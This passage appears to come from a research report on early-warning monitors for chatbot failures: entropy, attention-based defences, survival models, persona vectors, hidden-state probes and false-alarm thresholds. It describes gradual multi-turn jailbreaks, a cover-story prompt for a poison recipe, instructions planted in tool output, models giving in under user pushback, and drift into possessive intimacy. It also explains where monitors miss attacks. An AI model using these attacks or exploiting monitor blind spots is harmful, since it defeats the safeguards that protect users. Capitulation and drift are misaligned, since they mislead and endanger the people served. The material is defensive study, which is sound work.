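Semantic entropy seems better suited to the problem because it is calculated from the model's replies. If a jailbreak makes the model's tendency to follow instructions conflict with its safety training, ten sampled replies might include refusals, compliant answers and half-answers. Semantic entropy would then be high because the replies differ in meaning.

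*The Consistency Confound* (Trehan, 2025) tested this idea on Llama and Qwen models with two public sets of harmful prompts. The detector missed 85% to 98% of the prompts, and simpler measures of how much the replies varied did better. Small changes to the detector's settings also changed its results sharply. Nearly identical refusals caused 73% to 97% of the misses. Well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, and ten matching refusals have a semantic entropy of 0, so the detector classified the prompt as safe.

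AI agents did most of this research. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes how the agents set out to show that semantic entropy detects jailbreaks, then switched to studying why it doesn't. The resulting paper passed a code audit and a review by three AI reviewers and one human at a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The reviewers mostly accepted the negative result but pointed out that the method wasn't standard semantic entropy, because it grouped replies by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) instead of by whether they entailed each other.

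The method would be better at warning of a successful jailbreak than its miss rates suggest. If Wren refuses ten times out of ten to explain how to poison a dog, the attack has failed and no alarm is needed. Counting that refusal as a miss makes sense only if the aim is to identify people who make harmful requests.

In the more dangerous case, the customer's story about the retired chemist works completely. All ten sampled replies might then contain the recipe, and semantic entropy would again be 0. It would be high only if the attack succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Low semantic entropy therefore doesn't distinguish a firm refusal from reliable compliance, but reading one of the ten replies would.

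Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, try to avoid this by adding information about safety. Their probes, like those of Kossen and colleagues, use the hidden state just before the reply begins. A good result may depend largely on the added safety information, in which case it would be weak evidence that uncertainty itself reveals a jailbreak.

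### Evidence that builds up during a reply

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is another defence that uses entropy while the model is writing, but it measures how widely a layer's attention is spread over earlier tokens instead of how widely probability is spread over next tokens. It divides the attention entropy by its maximum, so 0 means all the attention is on one token and 1 means it is evenly spread. A model can spread its attention over the whole prompt and still be certain of the next word, so this is not a measure of output uncertainty. However, the method *TERM* uses to turn attention entropy into a signal could also be applied to token entropy.

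They begin with a baseline for each prompt, taken from the last part of the prompt itself. As the model writes, the software subtracts this baseline and a small margin from the current attention entropy. It adjusts the difference for scale and converts it to an activation *η*ₜ between 0 and 1. It then updates a running score:

*C*ₜ = *ρ* · *C*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *ρ*) · *η*ₜ

The constant *ρ* sets how much of the old score to keep. If *ρ* is 0.9 and the activation stays at 0.8, the score is 0.08 after one token, 0.52 after ten and 0.77 after thirty. A single activation of 0.8 followed by zeros would never raise the score above 0.08.

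As the score rises, the defence weakens the update that one layer makes to the hidden state, and at high scores it can reverse that update. It intervenes at every token, by a small or large amount, and never issues an alarm.

Dang and colleagues tested it against seven kinds of attack and on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. Removing parts of the method from Llama 3.1 8B showed how much the baseline and the running score matter:

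| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.1% | 5.6% |
| Full method | 97.0% | 1.4% |
| Without the prompt's baseline | 93.7% | 77.8% |
| Without the running score | 94.0% | 83.4% |

Without either part, the defence still blocks most attacks, but the model also refuses most of the harmless prompts. This is good evidence for comparing entropy with a local baseline and waiting for a rise to persist. An uncertainty monitor for Wren would probably need to do both.

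The results don't show that attention entropy can identify a jailbreak. Dang and colleagues warn that harmless replies can also produce a sustained rise, and they describe the score as a control signal, "not a label of harmfulness". To choose which layer to monitor, they measured how well attention entropy separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the best layers came close to an AUROC of 1.0. But the harmless prompts were school maths problems, which differ from harmful requests in far more than harmfulness. As with ERGO's resets, an intervention can work well even if its trigger would be unreliable as a warning.

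The benefit also varies between models. The share of attacks blocked rose from 44.6% to 87.0% for Qwen3 1.7B but only from 66.7% to 68.4% for Qwen3 8B. Dang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks to future work.

### Attacks spread over several turns

Early warning matters most for attacks that build up gradually. A user might start with innocent questions about garden chemicals and go a little further with each message, so no single message looks harmful. Detectors for such attacks exist, but the ones found for this report don't use the model's output uncertainty.

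*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) is the most useful of them as a template. It updates a score after every turn and stops the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. Its scores combine the output of existing jailbreak classifiers with a measure of how far a turn is from normal ones. It sets the threshold using recorded attacks for which the turn of the first harmful reply is known. Given 99 recorded attacks and a goal of stopping at least 90% of new attacks in time, it chooses the least strict threshold that stops 90 of the recorded attacks before the user sees the first harmful reply.

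The resulting guarantee holds for any score, as long as the new attacks come from the same mix as the recorded ones. It would hold even for an entropy score that can't tell attacks from harmless conversations, but meeting it might then mean stopping nearly all the harmless ones. A fair test of entropy could fix the share of attacks stopped and compare how many harmless conversations each score interrupts.

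In the main version of *Conf-Guard*, the model writes the harmful reply and the software then withholds it. This protects the user but doesn't predict the reply, so a successful stop isn't necessarily an early warning, and the lead time can be zero. A second version decides before the model replies, using only the latest message and the earlier turns.

*SafeDream* (2026) comes closer to prediction. It applies a CUSUM like the one above to a risk score for each turn, subtracting the average score of harmless conversations so that only a persistent excess builds up. Researchers could apply the same calculation to token entropy across turns. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) instead trains a model to read and rate the whole conversation. The model outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 on unfamiliar kinds of conversation.

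A detector that scores each prompt on its own can miss a gradual attack. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector has to take the earlier conversation into account, because a single prompt may not reveal intent that the attacker has spread over several turns.

Even an entropy monitor that follows the whole conversation could miss such an attack. G. and Lindsey found that surprising input raises a model's entropy, but an attacker who escalates gradually makes each message follow naturally from the last, so the harmful request may not be surprising when it arrives. Testing this would require gradual attacks that succeeded, similar attacks that failed, and harmless conversations on the same subjects, with entropy recorded at every turn before the first harmful reply.

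## Do other signals warn better than uncertainty?

Some other signals have better evidence of early warning than entropy does, though not for persona drift. A monitor that tracks changes in the user's messages gave a median of two turns' warning before a model abandoned a correct answer. Another, which reads the model's hidden states, went off about one turn before a jailbreak succeeded. A search found no comparable lead time for entropy. But it found almost no tests comparing these signals with entropy on the same conversations, and some of the published results look weaker on inspection.

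### Predicting when a model gives in

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, used survival analysis, a method from medicine for studying how long patients live. They started from questions that nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had answered correctly. A scripted user then pushed back up to eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming to be an expert. The study covers 36,951 turns and counts the first wrong answer as the failure, so it measures capitulation.

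The hazard *h*(*t*) is the chance that a conversation fails at turn *t*, given that it hasn't failed before. Survival *S*(*t*) is the chance that it gets past turn *t* without failing:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

Suppose Wren tells 100 customers that rhubarb leaves are poisonous, and each customer pushes back three times.

| Pushback | Conversations still sound | Wren gives in | Hazard | Survival |
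|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 72% |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 25% | 54% |

The hazard can rise or fall, whereas survival can only fall. The 54 conversations that never fail are still included as cases that lasted at least three pushbacks.

Li, Krishnan and Padman predicted the time of failure from the user's message length, the subject, the question's difficulty, which model was used and three measures of topic shift. The main measure of topic shift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of consecutive user messages, which is 0 if the messages have the same meaning and about 1 if they are unrelated. None of the inputs measures the model's uncertainty.

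The best versions reached a concordance of 0.874 on test conversations. Concordance is like AUROC for failure times. It is the chance that, of two conversations, the one that fails sooner has the higher predicted risk.

Abrupt topic shifts had the largest effect. For GPT-4o, a shift of 1 multiplied the hazard by about 4.7, so a shift 0.2 larger would raise it by about 36%. But the subject never really changes in these conversations, because six of the eight pushbacks have fixed wording and the other two only insert a wrong answer. The measure therefore mostly reflects the order of the pushbacks. Moving from "Are you sure?" to a message that names a wrong answer changes the meaning a lot, and it may also be a stronger push. Wren's customer, by contrast, changes the subject from seedlings to her father's death.

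### Two doubts about the prediction

Differences between models could account for much of the concordance. Suppose one model gives in to 80% of users and another to 10%, with equal numbers of conversations. A score based only on the model's name would have an AUROC of 0.85, but it would be useless to a seed company that runs only one of them.

Models also differ in when they fail. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave agents 20 chances to take a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one. The agents took the small reward in about one in six of 84,540 runs. GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B tended to take it early, while Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3 235B were more reliable.

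Li, Krishnan and Padman don't report the concordance without model identity, so we don't know how much model identity contributes. Their best versions have only 12 inputs, although the full list comes to 21 when each subject, difficulty level and model has its own variable. They must have left some out, but they don't say which.

Their most surprising claim is that accumulated topic shift protects a model, extending the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. This may largely be an effect of conversation length. If the topic shifts by 0.3 with each message after the first, a conversation that fails at turn 2 has accumulated 0.3, and one that lasts until turn 8 has accumulated 2.1. The longer conversation would have the higher total even if topic shift had no effect on survival. The versions with the best concordance are vulnerable to this error because they use one summary of topic shift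 for each whole conversation.

The prediction errors also look suspicious. They fall sharply in the last turns, and one version's error at turn 8 is 0.000, which would mean perfect prediction. The inputs may contain information about how long each conversation lasted, or the cause may be how conversations that never failed were handled.

Li, Krishnan and Padman also fitted Cox models, which compare conversations at the same turn, and these showed a protective effect too. Length alone can't explain that result, but selection might, because a model that has already withstood several very different pushbacks probably holds its answer firmly. Another part of the paper contradicts the claim of protection. It describes conversations with the most accumulated shift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones.

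### A two-turn warning

To turn the survival model into an alarm, Li, Krishnan and Padman calculated the risk of failure within the next two turns:

risk = 1 − *S*(*t* + 2) / *S*(*t*)

In the rhubarb example, the risk after the first pushback is 1 − 0.54/0.80, or 32.5%. The alarm goes off when the risk exceeds a threshold set on the training data. The table compares this alarm with a simpler one based on topic shift alone.

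| Result | Survival model | Topic shift alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failing conversations with an alarm before the failure | 76% | 62% |
| False-alarm rate | 19% | 32% |
| Average turn of the first alarm in failing conversations | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The survival model's median lead time was two turns. Its precision was about 87%, partly because 88 of the 140 test conversations failed.

These results may be inflated. Li, Krishnan and Padman don't explain whether the alarm recalculated its summaries using only the turns so far or used summaries of complete conversations, which would include turns that hadn't happened yet. The topic-shift alarm is less likely to have this problem, and it still caught failing conversations about twice as often as it interrupted sound ones.

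The alarm test also used only 140 conversations, though a fifth of the full data should be more than 800. Since 140 is exactly a fifth of the benchmark's 700 questions, the test may have covered only one model. That would make its results more relevant to Wren, because differences between models couldn't have improved them.

### Persona vectors

An operator with access to hidden states can look for a particular trait instead of inferring trouble from the user's messages. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe the method. The software prompts a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, in one set of replies and to avoid it in another. It then averages the activations over each set and subtracts:

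persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

Projecting a new reply's activations onto this vector measures how strongly the trait is present. The Assistant Axis uses a similar subtraction, but a persona vector could identify which trait has changed, which a low position on the axis doesn't do. Knowing the trait would help in responding to an alarm, since Leins and colleagues found that monitoring helped most when it determined the content of a reminder as well as its timing.

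Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors predicted and controlled personality changes, but those changes came from further training on narrow material, not from a conversation. *Neural Transparency* (2025) comes closer to live use. Its persona scores, read from a system prompt before any reply, rose with the level of the trait specified in the prompt. But an explicit instruction to flatter is easier to recognise than gradual drift under an unchanged prompt.

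Internal measures don't necessarily warn earlier than behaviour does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor by Nghiem and colleagues that distinguished harmful from harmless further training almost perfectly. But the monitor detected significant drift only around the time the model's replies became measurably misaligned.

Zeng and colleagues extended the method to 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. Both models normally showed empathy, but they showed little boundary-violating intimacy unless the researchers added its vector. A vector like this might help detect drift in Wren, whose warmth is acceptable at turn 12 but becomes possessive by turn 33. However, Zeng and colleagues tested steering but not whether the vectors detect drift.

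Some vectors are also hard to build. When Zeng and colleagues tried to build one for the trait "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples that the method needs, so they had to take the vector from a version of the model with further training.

### Predicting failure from hidden states

*Goal-Drift Probes* trained probes to predict the failure itself in an agent running on Qwen2.5 7B in ALFWorld, the simulated household that Lin and colleagues also used. The probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. On separate collections of runs, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91, which is probably a better guide to performance in use.

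These scores are well above those Lin and colleagues got from the step count or stated confidence, but the gap doesn't measure the advantage of hidden states because the models and test designs also differ. The probes' AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher after the researchers used linear regression to remove the step number from the activations, so the probes weren't relying only on the step number. But a probe that detects failure three steps ahead in recorded runs may give many false alarms in a live run, where nobody knows how far away the failure is.

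So far, hidden states have mainly helped predict capitulation within the reply where it happens. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, trained a small network to compress hidden states into 128 numbers that predict their own next values. These numbers, taken from the first 5% to 10% of a reply, helped predict whether the model would give in to the user. Predictions improved when training also included examples labelled as sycophantic or not. Software using this method could stop Wren before it finished withdrawing the rhubarb warning, but it could not alert the operator a turn earlier.

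The text of a conversation can be almost as informative as the model's activations. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared activation probes with classifiers that used only words. In two Qwen models, the probes did about as well as the classifiers when weak cases were included, and 3 to 5 percentage points better on strong ones. An operator would have to decide whether that gain justifies getting access to the model's internals.

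*SafeDream* has the clearest evidence of how many turns ahead a warning can come. It reads hidden states from Qwen2.5 7B before each reply, converts them into a risk score and adds up the excess with a CUSUM (cumulative sum). If the total is in an ambiguous range, a small network simulates the next three turns eight times with attack-like messages and eight times with harmless ones. The alarm goes off if the attack-like messages raise the simulated risk much more than the harmless ones do.

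On three sets of gradual jailbreaks, the detector raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply, with false-alarm rates between 6.6% and 8.0%. The harmless conversations used to measure false alarms covered the same topics as the attacks, so the detector couldn't rely on topic alone. Five detectors that judged each turn separately raised the alarm, on average, only after the first harmful reply. None of the eight methods in the comparison used entropy.

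Current entropy can't reflect the user's next message. The simulation partly accounts for it by estimating how the model would respond if the user pushed further. A similar test for Wren could simulate several emotional messages, but it would first require examples of conversations in which such messages caused drift.

### Comparing a conversation with a reference

A black-box detector works without access to the model's internals, so it suits a business that uses a commercial API. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes one for coding agents, built at Yiluo Technology. It compares each user message with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. One of the bad ones describes putting a secret key in a file because the project is small. The score is

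similarity to the three closest good habits − similarity to the three closest bad habits

and a low value triggers a warning, which the software adds to the model's instructions.

Wang calls this persona drift detection, but the detector scores the user's requests, not the model's replies. It would give the same score whether the model followed a dangerous request or refused it. If Wren wrote about "our garden" in reply to a plain question about soil, the detector would miss it.

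On 100 invented messages, half of them bad, the detector initially had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for keyword matching. Wang then rewrote ten examples based on the detector's mistakes and added them to the list of bad habits. After that, the AUROC on the same messages was 0.92. The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for real coding sessions, but the section on that test says the results are still to come.

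Wang also checked whether the warnings changed the replies of six models. The average behaviour score rose only from 0.83 to 0.84 out of 1, which could be chance, but the models became better at refusing to go along with invented past agreements.

The Intent Drift Score, from the workshop paper *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, combines signals about meaning, structure and timing to measure how far a conversation has moved from what the user wanted. Its correlation with human ratings was above 0.82. It identified drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, but these are weak baselines because they measure word overlap and were designed for translations and summaries. By design, the score moves in only one direction as a conversation grows, so it can't show a recovery and, like accumulated topic shift, may partly measure length.

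Comparing the model's replies is a more direct way to detect persona drift. Luo and Laban, and Ding and colleagues, do this with fixed questions, which can reveal a change of character even when output uncertainty is low, but only after the change has happened.

*Drift No More?* (2025) makes the comparison with probabilities, measuring how far a model's predictions differ from those of a reference model that keeps to the goal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

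*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) ln( *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*) )

where *p* is the tested model's probability for token *v* and *q* is the reference's. Suppose the reference gives "I'm a gardening helper" 98% and "I do get lonely" 2%, while a drifted Wren gives the reverse. Both have an entropy of 0.10 nats, but the divergence is 3.7 nats. It detects exactly the confident change that entropy misses.

In the paper's tests, divergence tended to settle at a stable level instead of growing without limit, and corrective messages lowered that level. To measure divergence, Wren's operator would first need a suitable reference. The same model, given its original instructions and only the latest message, might work, but this comparison could flag a reply that differed only because it drew on the earlier conversation.

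### Direct comparisons with entropy

A non-exhaustive search found no study comparing entropy with these other signals for predicting persona drift, capitulation or jailbreaks. The closest study is *LProp* (2026), which compares a hidden-state predictor with token entropy, semantic entropy and a semantic entropy probe. Each ranks the same answers from AI agents by how likely they are to be wrong. The predictor is trained on answers already marked right or wrong, while semantic entropy uses no such labels, so the comparison also tests the value of labelled data.

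A more direct test could build on Li, Krishnan and Padman's suggestion to add confidence estimates to their survival model. Researchers could fit the survival model to conversations with a single language model, once with the entropy of the previous reply as a predictor and once without, and check whether entropy improves predictions on new conversations. To test this for persona drift, they would also need a new set of labelled conversations.

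| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Failures in the tests | Evidence of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | token probabilities or sampled replies | from none to ten replies per turn | task failure, capitulation, harmful prompts | no figure in turns; weak halfway through research tasks |
| Survival model of Li, Krishnan and Padman | conversation text | embeddings, labelled conversations | capitulation | median of two turns, possibly inflated |
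| Persona vectors | hidden states | small once built | trait changes from further training | no figure in turns |
| *Goal-Drift Probes* | hidden states | small after training on labelled runs | failed household tasks | three steps |
| *SafeDream* | hidden states | a small extra network, labelled attacks | gradual jailbreaks | 1.06 to 1.20 turns on average |
| Fixed test questions | conversation text | a few short answers per check | persona drift | measures drift already present |
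| Divergence from a reference | both models' token probabilities | a second model run per reply | drift from a goal | no figure in turns |
| Wang's detector | user messages | about two seconds per message without a graphics processor | risky requests to coding agents | none |
| Intent Drift Score | conversation text | grows in proportion to length | drift from the user's intent | earlier than word-overlap scores; no figure in turns |

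## What do false alarms cost?

If persona failures are rare, most alarms will be false even when the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose the seed company's chatbot holds 100,000 conversations, of which 1% fail. An alarm that catches 80% of the failures and goes off in 5% of the sound conversations gives

true alarms = 1,000 × 0.80 = 800

false alarms = 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950

precision = 800 / (800 + 4,950) ≈ 14%

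About six alarms in seven would interrupt a customer whose conversation was fine, and the monitor would still miss 200 failures. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8%. If only 0.1% of conversations failed and the false-alarm rate was 5%, just 1.6% of alarms would be correct.

Published precision figures can hide this problem. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a model for emotional-support conversations that switches to crisis intervention when it detects high risk. The model caught 80.7% of high-risk cases, with a false-alarm rate of 3.05% and a precision of 96.4%. Those figures are consistent only if the test had about as many normal cases as high-risk ones. If 1% of conversations were high-risk, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 21%.

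### Many checks in one conversation

The 5% in the example covers a whole conversation, but a monitor that checks every turn has many chances to go wrong. If each turn of a sound conversation had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and turns were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 turns would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Keeping it to 5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per turn.

Turns in a conversation aren't independent, though, and false alarms can cluster just as breaks in the persona can. If each of *n* checks has a false-alarm chance of *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is between *p* and *np*, capped at 1 (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). For 100 turns at 1% each, that range is 1% to 100%.

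The share of real conversations with a false alarm is probably well below 63%, because a customer who asks for a poem at turn 10 may well want another at turn 11. Suppose 10% of customers like asking for poems and have a 10% chance of a false alarm at each turn, while the others have none. The average is still 1% per turn, but only about 10% of conversations have a false alarm, and those have about ten each. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate per turn alone how many people the alarm will disturb.

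### One threshold for the whole conversation

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold using whole conversations. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with conversations already labelled safe or unsafe. An operator could take the most suspicious score from each sound conversation and choose a threshold that few of these scores cross. If *k* of *n* sound conversations would set off the alarm, and *ε* is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, the rule is to use the most sensitive threshold for which

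(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*

With 99 sound conversations and a 5% limit on false alarms, the rule allows up to four of them to set off the alarm. It needs no assumption about how turns depend on each other, because each conversation's most suspicious score already reflects that dependence. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average if new conversations come from the same mix as the old ones. Gao calculates that an operator who wants 95% confidence in a 5% limit needs at least 59 independent sound conversations.

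Another approach, sequential testing, keeps a running score that starts at 1 and rises when the evidence points to failure. While the conversation is sound, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that gives the gambler no advantage, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore gives false alarms in at most 5% of sound conversations, however long they run and however often the software checks. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses this method for AI agents. The score is hard to build because it requires an estimate of how likely each series of values is in sound and in failing conversations. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, one such test exceeded its false-alarm limit at two settings.

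The comparison between a single threshold and sequential tests covered maths solutions, single harmful exchanges and longer chats in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The single threshold flagged wrong maths solutions about halfway through. The sequential tests caught more of them, but later. In the longer chats, every monitor relied on a general safety classifier and caught fewer than 80% of failures.

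Their last experiment comes closest to testing an uncertainty alarm. They replaced a model trained to check maths with the token probabilities of the model solving the problems. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the trained checker caught more than 90% of wrong solutions and the token probabilities caught about 50%. An alarm that went off at random in 30% of solutions would have caught 30% of the wrong ones. Measures that used the full spread of probability over tokens did no better than the token probabilities. The experiment used an old 7-billion-parameter model, but it suggests that token probabilities would catch few failures at a false-alarm rate that Wren's operator could accept.

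### When a threshold stops working

A monitor with a high AUROC may still catch few cases at any threshold that keeps false alarms rare. Gao tested monitors that read an agent's hidden states to predict whether it would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. One had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, and only the most extreme scores matter when false alarms must be rare. Two monitors in other tests caught 64% and 72% of cases at their 5% thresholds.

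False-alarm rates can also change between calibration and use. Two other versions of Gao's agent monitor had thresholds set for a 10% rate, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains that this is likely in deployed systems because users adapt to earlier replies, the mix of users changes and developers update the model. The paper argues for a general approach and reports no experiments, but its advice to rebuild guarantees after such changes is practical. Wren's operator might need a new threshold even without a model update, for example if users ask different questions in spring.

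### Adding up small deviations

Persona drift may raise entropy only slightly at each turn, so no single value is alarming. Change-point detection looks for when a series moves from one typical pattern to another. The CUSUM method that Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied to jailbreak prompts does this by keeping a running total of deviations above normal. A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

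Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, sets out the classical limit on this trade-off. When false alarms are rare,

average delay ≥ ln *γ* / *D*

where *γ* is the average number of checks between false alarms and *D* is the average evidence, in nats, that each check provides after the change. (*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the values seen after the change and those seen before it.) The table applies the formula to turns of a conversation. Nobody seems to have measured *D* for persona drift, so the values are invented.

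| Evidence per turn | Shortest delay with one false alarm per 1,000 turns | With one per 10,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 nats | 27.6 turns | 36.8 turns |
| 0.5 nats | 13.8 turns | 18.4 turns |
| 2 nats | 3.5 turns | 4.6 turns |

Wren starts to drift at turn 19 and collapses at turn 36. At 0.5 nats per turn, the more sensitive alarm would go off at about turn 33 at best, and the stricter one at about turn 37, after the collapse. But even one false alarm per 1,000 turns would affect about 10% of 100-turn conversations without drift.

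Itkin tested detectors that used signals such as token probabilities to find made-up claims in model-written text. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector caught only 24% of cases, with a delay of 11.5 tokens on those it caught. According to the abstract, every detector caught less than a third of cases, although one caught 40% in the detailed results. Counting each miss as the longest possible delay raised the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

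A better score for each token accounted for most of the 19 tokens saved over a simple detector, and adding up the scores contributed only 4.5. But adding up scores made a large difference in Alshaalan and Rodrigues' tests. On the same entropy values from Llama 2 7B, the running total had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the highest single value. A likely reason is that the attacks raised entropy over many tokens, while the made-up passages averaged only about 11 tokens. Slow persona drift may be more like the attacks, in which case adding up the scores would help more.

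Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that the classical guarantees don't cover their detector, because the entropies of neighbouring tokens depend on each other. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses a CUSUM on entropy to decide when a model has reasoned long enough, expresses more confidence that the method tolerates dependence. An operator could avoid relying on either view by setting the CUSUM's threshold using whole conversations, as described above.

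### Harmless conversations that look suspicious

False alarms will probably affect some customers more than others. *WaterMod* (2025) found that token entropy was lower when models did maths and coding than when they continued ordinary text, and creative writing, role-play and emotional talk allow even more wordings. A single threshold could therefore flag many people for asking Wren for a story.

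A search found no measured false-alarm rates for entropy by type of conversation, and the nearest evidence comes from other monitors. *YouthSafe* (2025) reports that a safety classifier for young people's chats sometimes mistook fictional dialogue for real danger, but it gives no rate. In Gao's agent test, a monitor that read only text had a false-alarm rate of 14.3% on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack and 2.7% overall, but those rates are based on only two false alarms.

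An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide a very high rate for one group. If 10% of Wren's customers want creative writing and the alarm goes off falsely in 41% of their conversations, but in only 1% of the others, the overall rate is 5%. A separate threshold for each group would help, though each would need its own set of conversations without drift. Comparing each conversation with its own first turns would help customers who want verse from the start, but not those who ask about blight and then want a poem.

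### What an alarm sets off

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. The table shows the likely effect on a customer who was doing nothing wrong. A search found no study that measured these effects on chat users.

| Response | Likely cost to the customer |
|---|---|
| Hidden reminder of the role | a reply that may suddenly sound more formal |
| Context reset | lost details and an abrupt change of tone |
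| Switch to a stronger model | a longer wait and a different voice |
| Human review | a stranger reads a private conversation |
| Ending the chat | no answer, perhaps just after she has mentioned her father's death |

Human review also takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes each, checking the 5,750 alarms would take 479 hours, or 36 minutes for each real failure found. Switching models could set off the alarm again, because the switch itself can raise entropy.

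False alarms do less harm if the alarm only triggers a second automatic check that the customer never sees. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this on a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. Sending only the prompts with suspicious entropy to a safety classifier reduced the classifier's work by up to 42% without making detection worse overall. In the seed company's case, suppose a second check confirms 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. That leaves 720 true alarms and about 248 false ones, for a precision of 74%. Precision would be lower if both checks tended to mistake the same harmless conversations for failures.

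False alarms can keep a robot from completing safe tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a robot agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guardrail and 45.2% with one that wrongly flagged 26.8% of safe tasks.

### When is it worth acting?

An operator should act on an alarm when the expected harm avoided is greater than the expected cost of acting. Let *q* be the alarm's precision, *B* the average benefit of acting on a real failure and *C* the average cost of acting on a sound conversation. Acting is worthwhile if

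*q* · *B* > (1 − *q*) · *C*

At a precision of 14%, *B* has to be more than about six times *C*. The same rule gives a break-even false-alarm rate:

*f*\* = *p* / (1 − *p*) · *d* · *B* / *C*

where *p* is the share of conversations that fail and *d* is the share of failures caught. With *p* at 1% and *d* at 80%, *f*\* is 0.8% if the benefit and cost are equal, 8% if the benefit is ten times the cost, and 81% if it is a hundred times the cost. A 5% false-alarm rate might therefore be acceptable for human review but far too high for ending chats. For a nearly free reminder, the break-even rate is so high that the operator could simply remind the model in every conversation. *B* counts only the harm that the response actually prevents, so it shrinks when the alarm comes late.

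Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, apply this reasoning to simulated robot arms. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress, and the system then resets the scene and starts again. They treat a reset as costing one unit and a typical successful run as costing 0.1. The robot failed in 13.7% of runs, and the monitor caught 87.9% of those failures. But it caught them late, at step 133 of 220 on average, so each true alarm saved only about 0.09 units of running time. Each false alarm cost about 1.24 units, mainly for the reset and a new attempt. The break-even rate is therefore

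*f*\* = (0.137 / 0.863) × 0.879 × (0.09 / 1.24) ≈ 1%

Using the monitor would have been better than never intervening only if its false-alarm rate had been below 1.01%. Its threshold had been set for a rate of 5%, and the actual rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than doing nothing. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% with the two main robot systems.

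In a robot-arm study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, none of the real monitors clearly beat never intervening in the 15 main comparisons, though most scored well on standard measures such as AUROC. When thresholds were chosen to minimise cost, five of eight setups never raised an alarm on new runs. A gentler response, in which the arm backed off and tried again, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13 but still produced no clear benefit. One monitor did reduce the cost slightly with a weakened robot that failed in 34% of runs.

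Every failure in these simulations was a run that hit its time limit, so an early alarm could save only time. Preventing a chatbot from encouraging a distressed person to withdraw from others would be worth far more. The method still applies to Wren, but with different numbers.

For AI agents, *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports interventions that rescued 7 failing runs but ruined 11 that would have succeeded. Whether intervening helped depended on how often the agent failed without it, and in one case that rate had to exceed 74%. Intervening can also help when a restart takes little compute, and restarting an agent that works alone doesn't annoy a customer. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system that restarts unpromising runs and uses 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens,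 with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Early warnings in ecology

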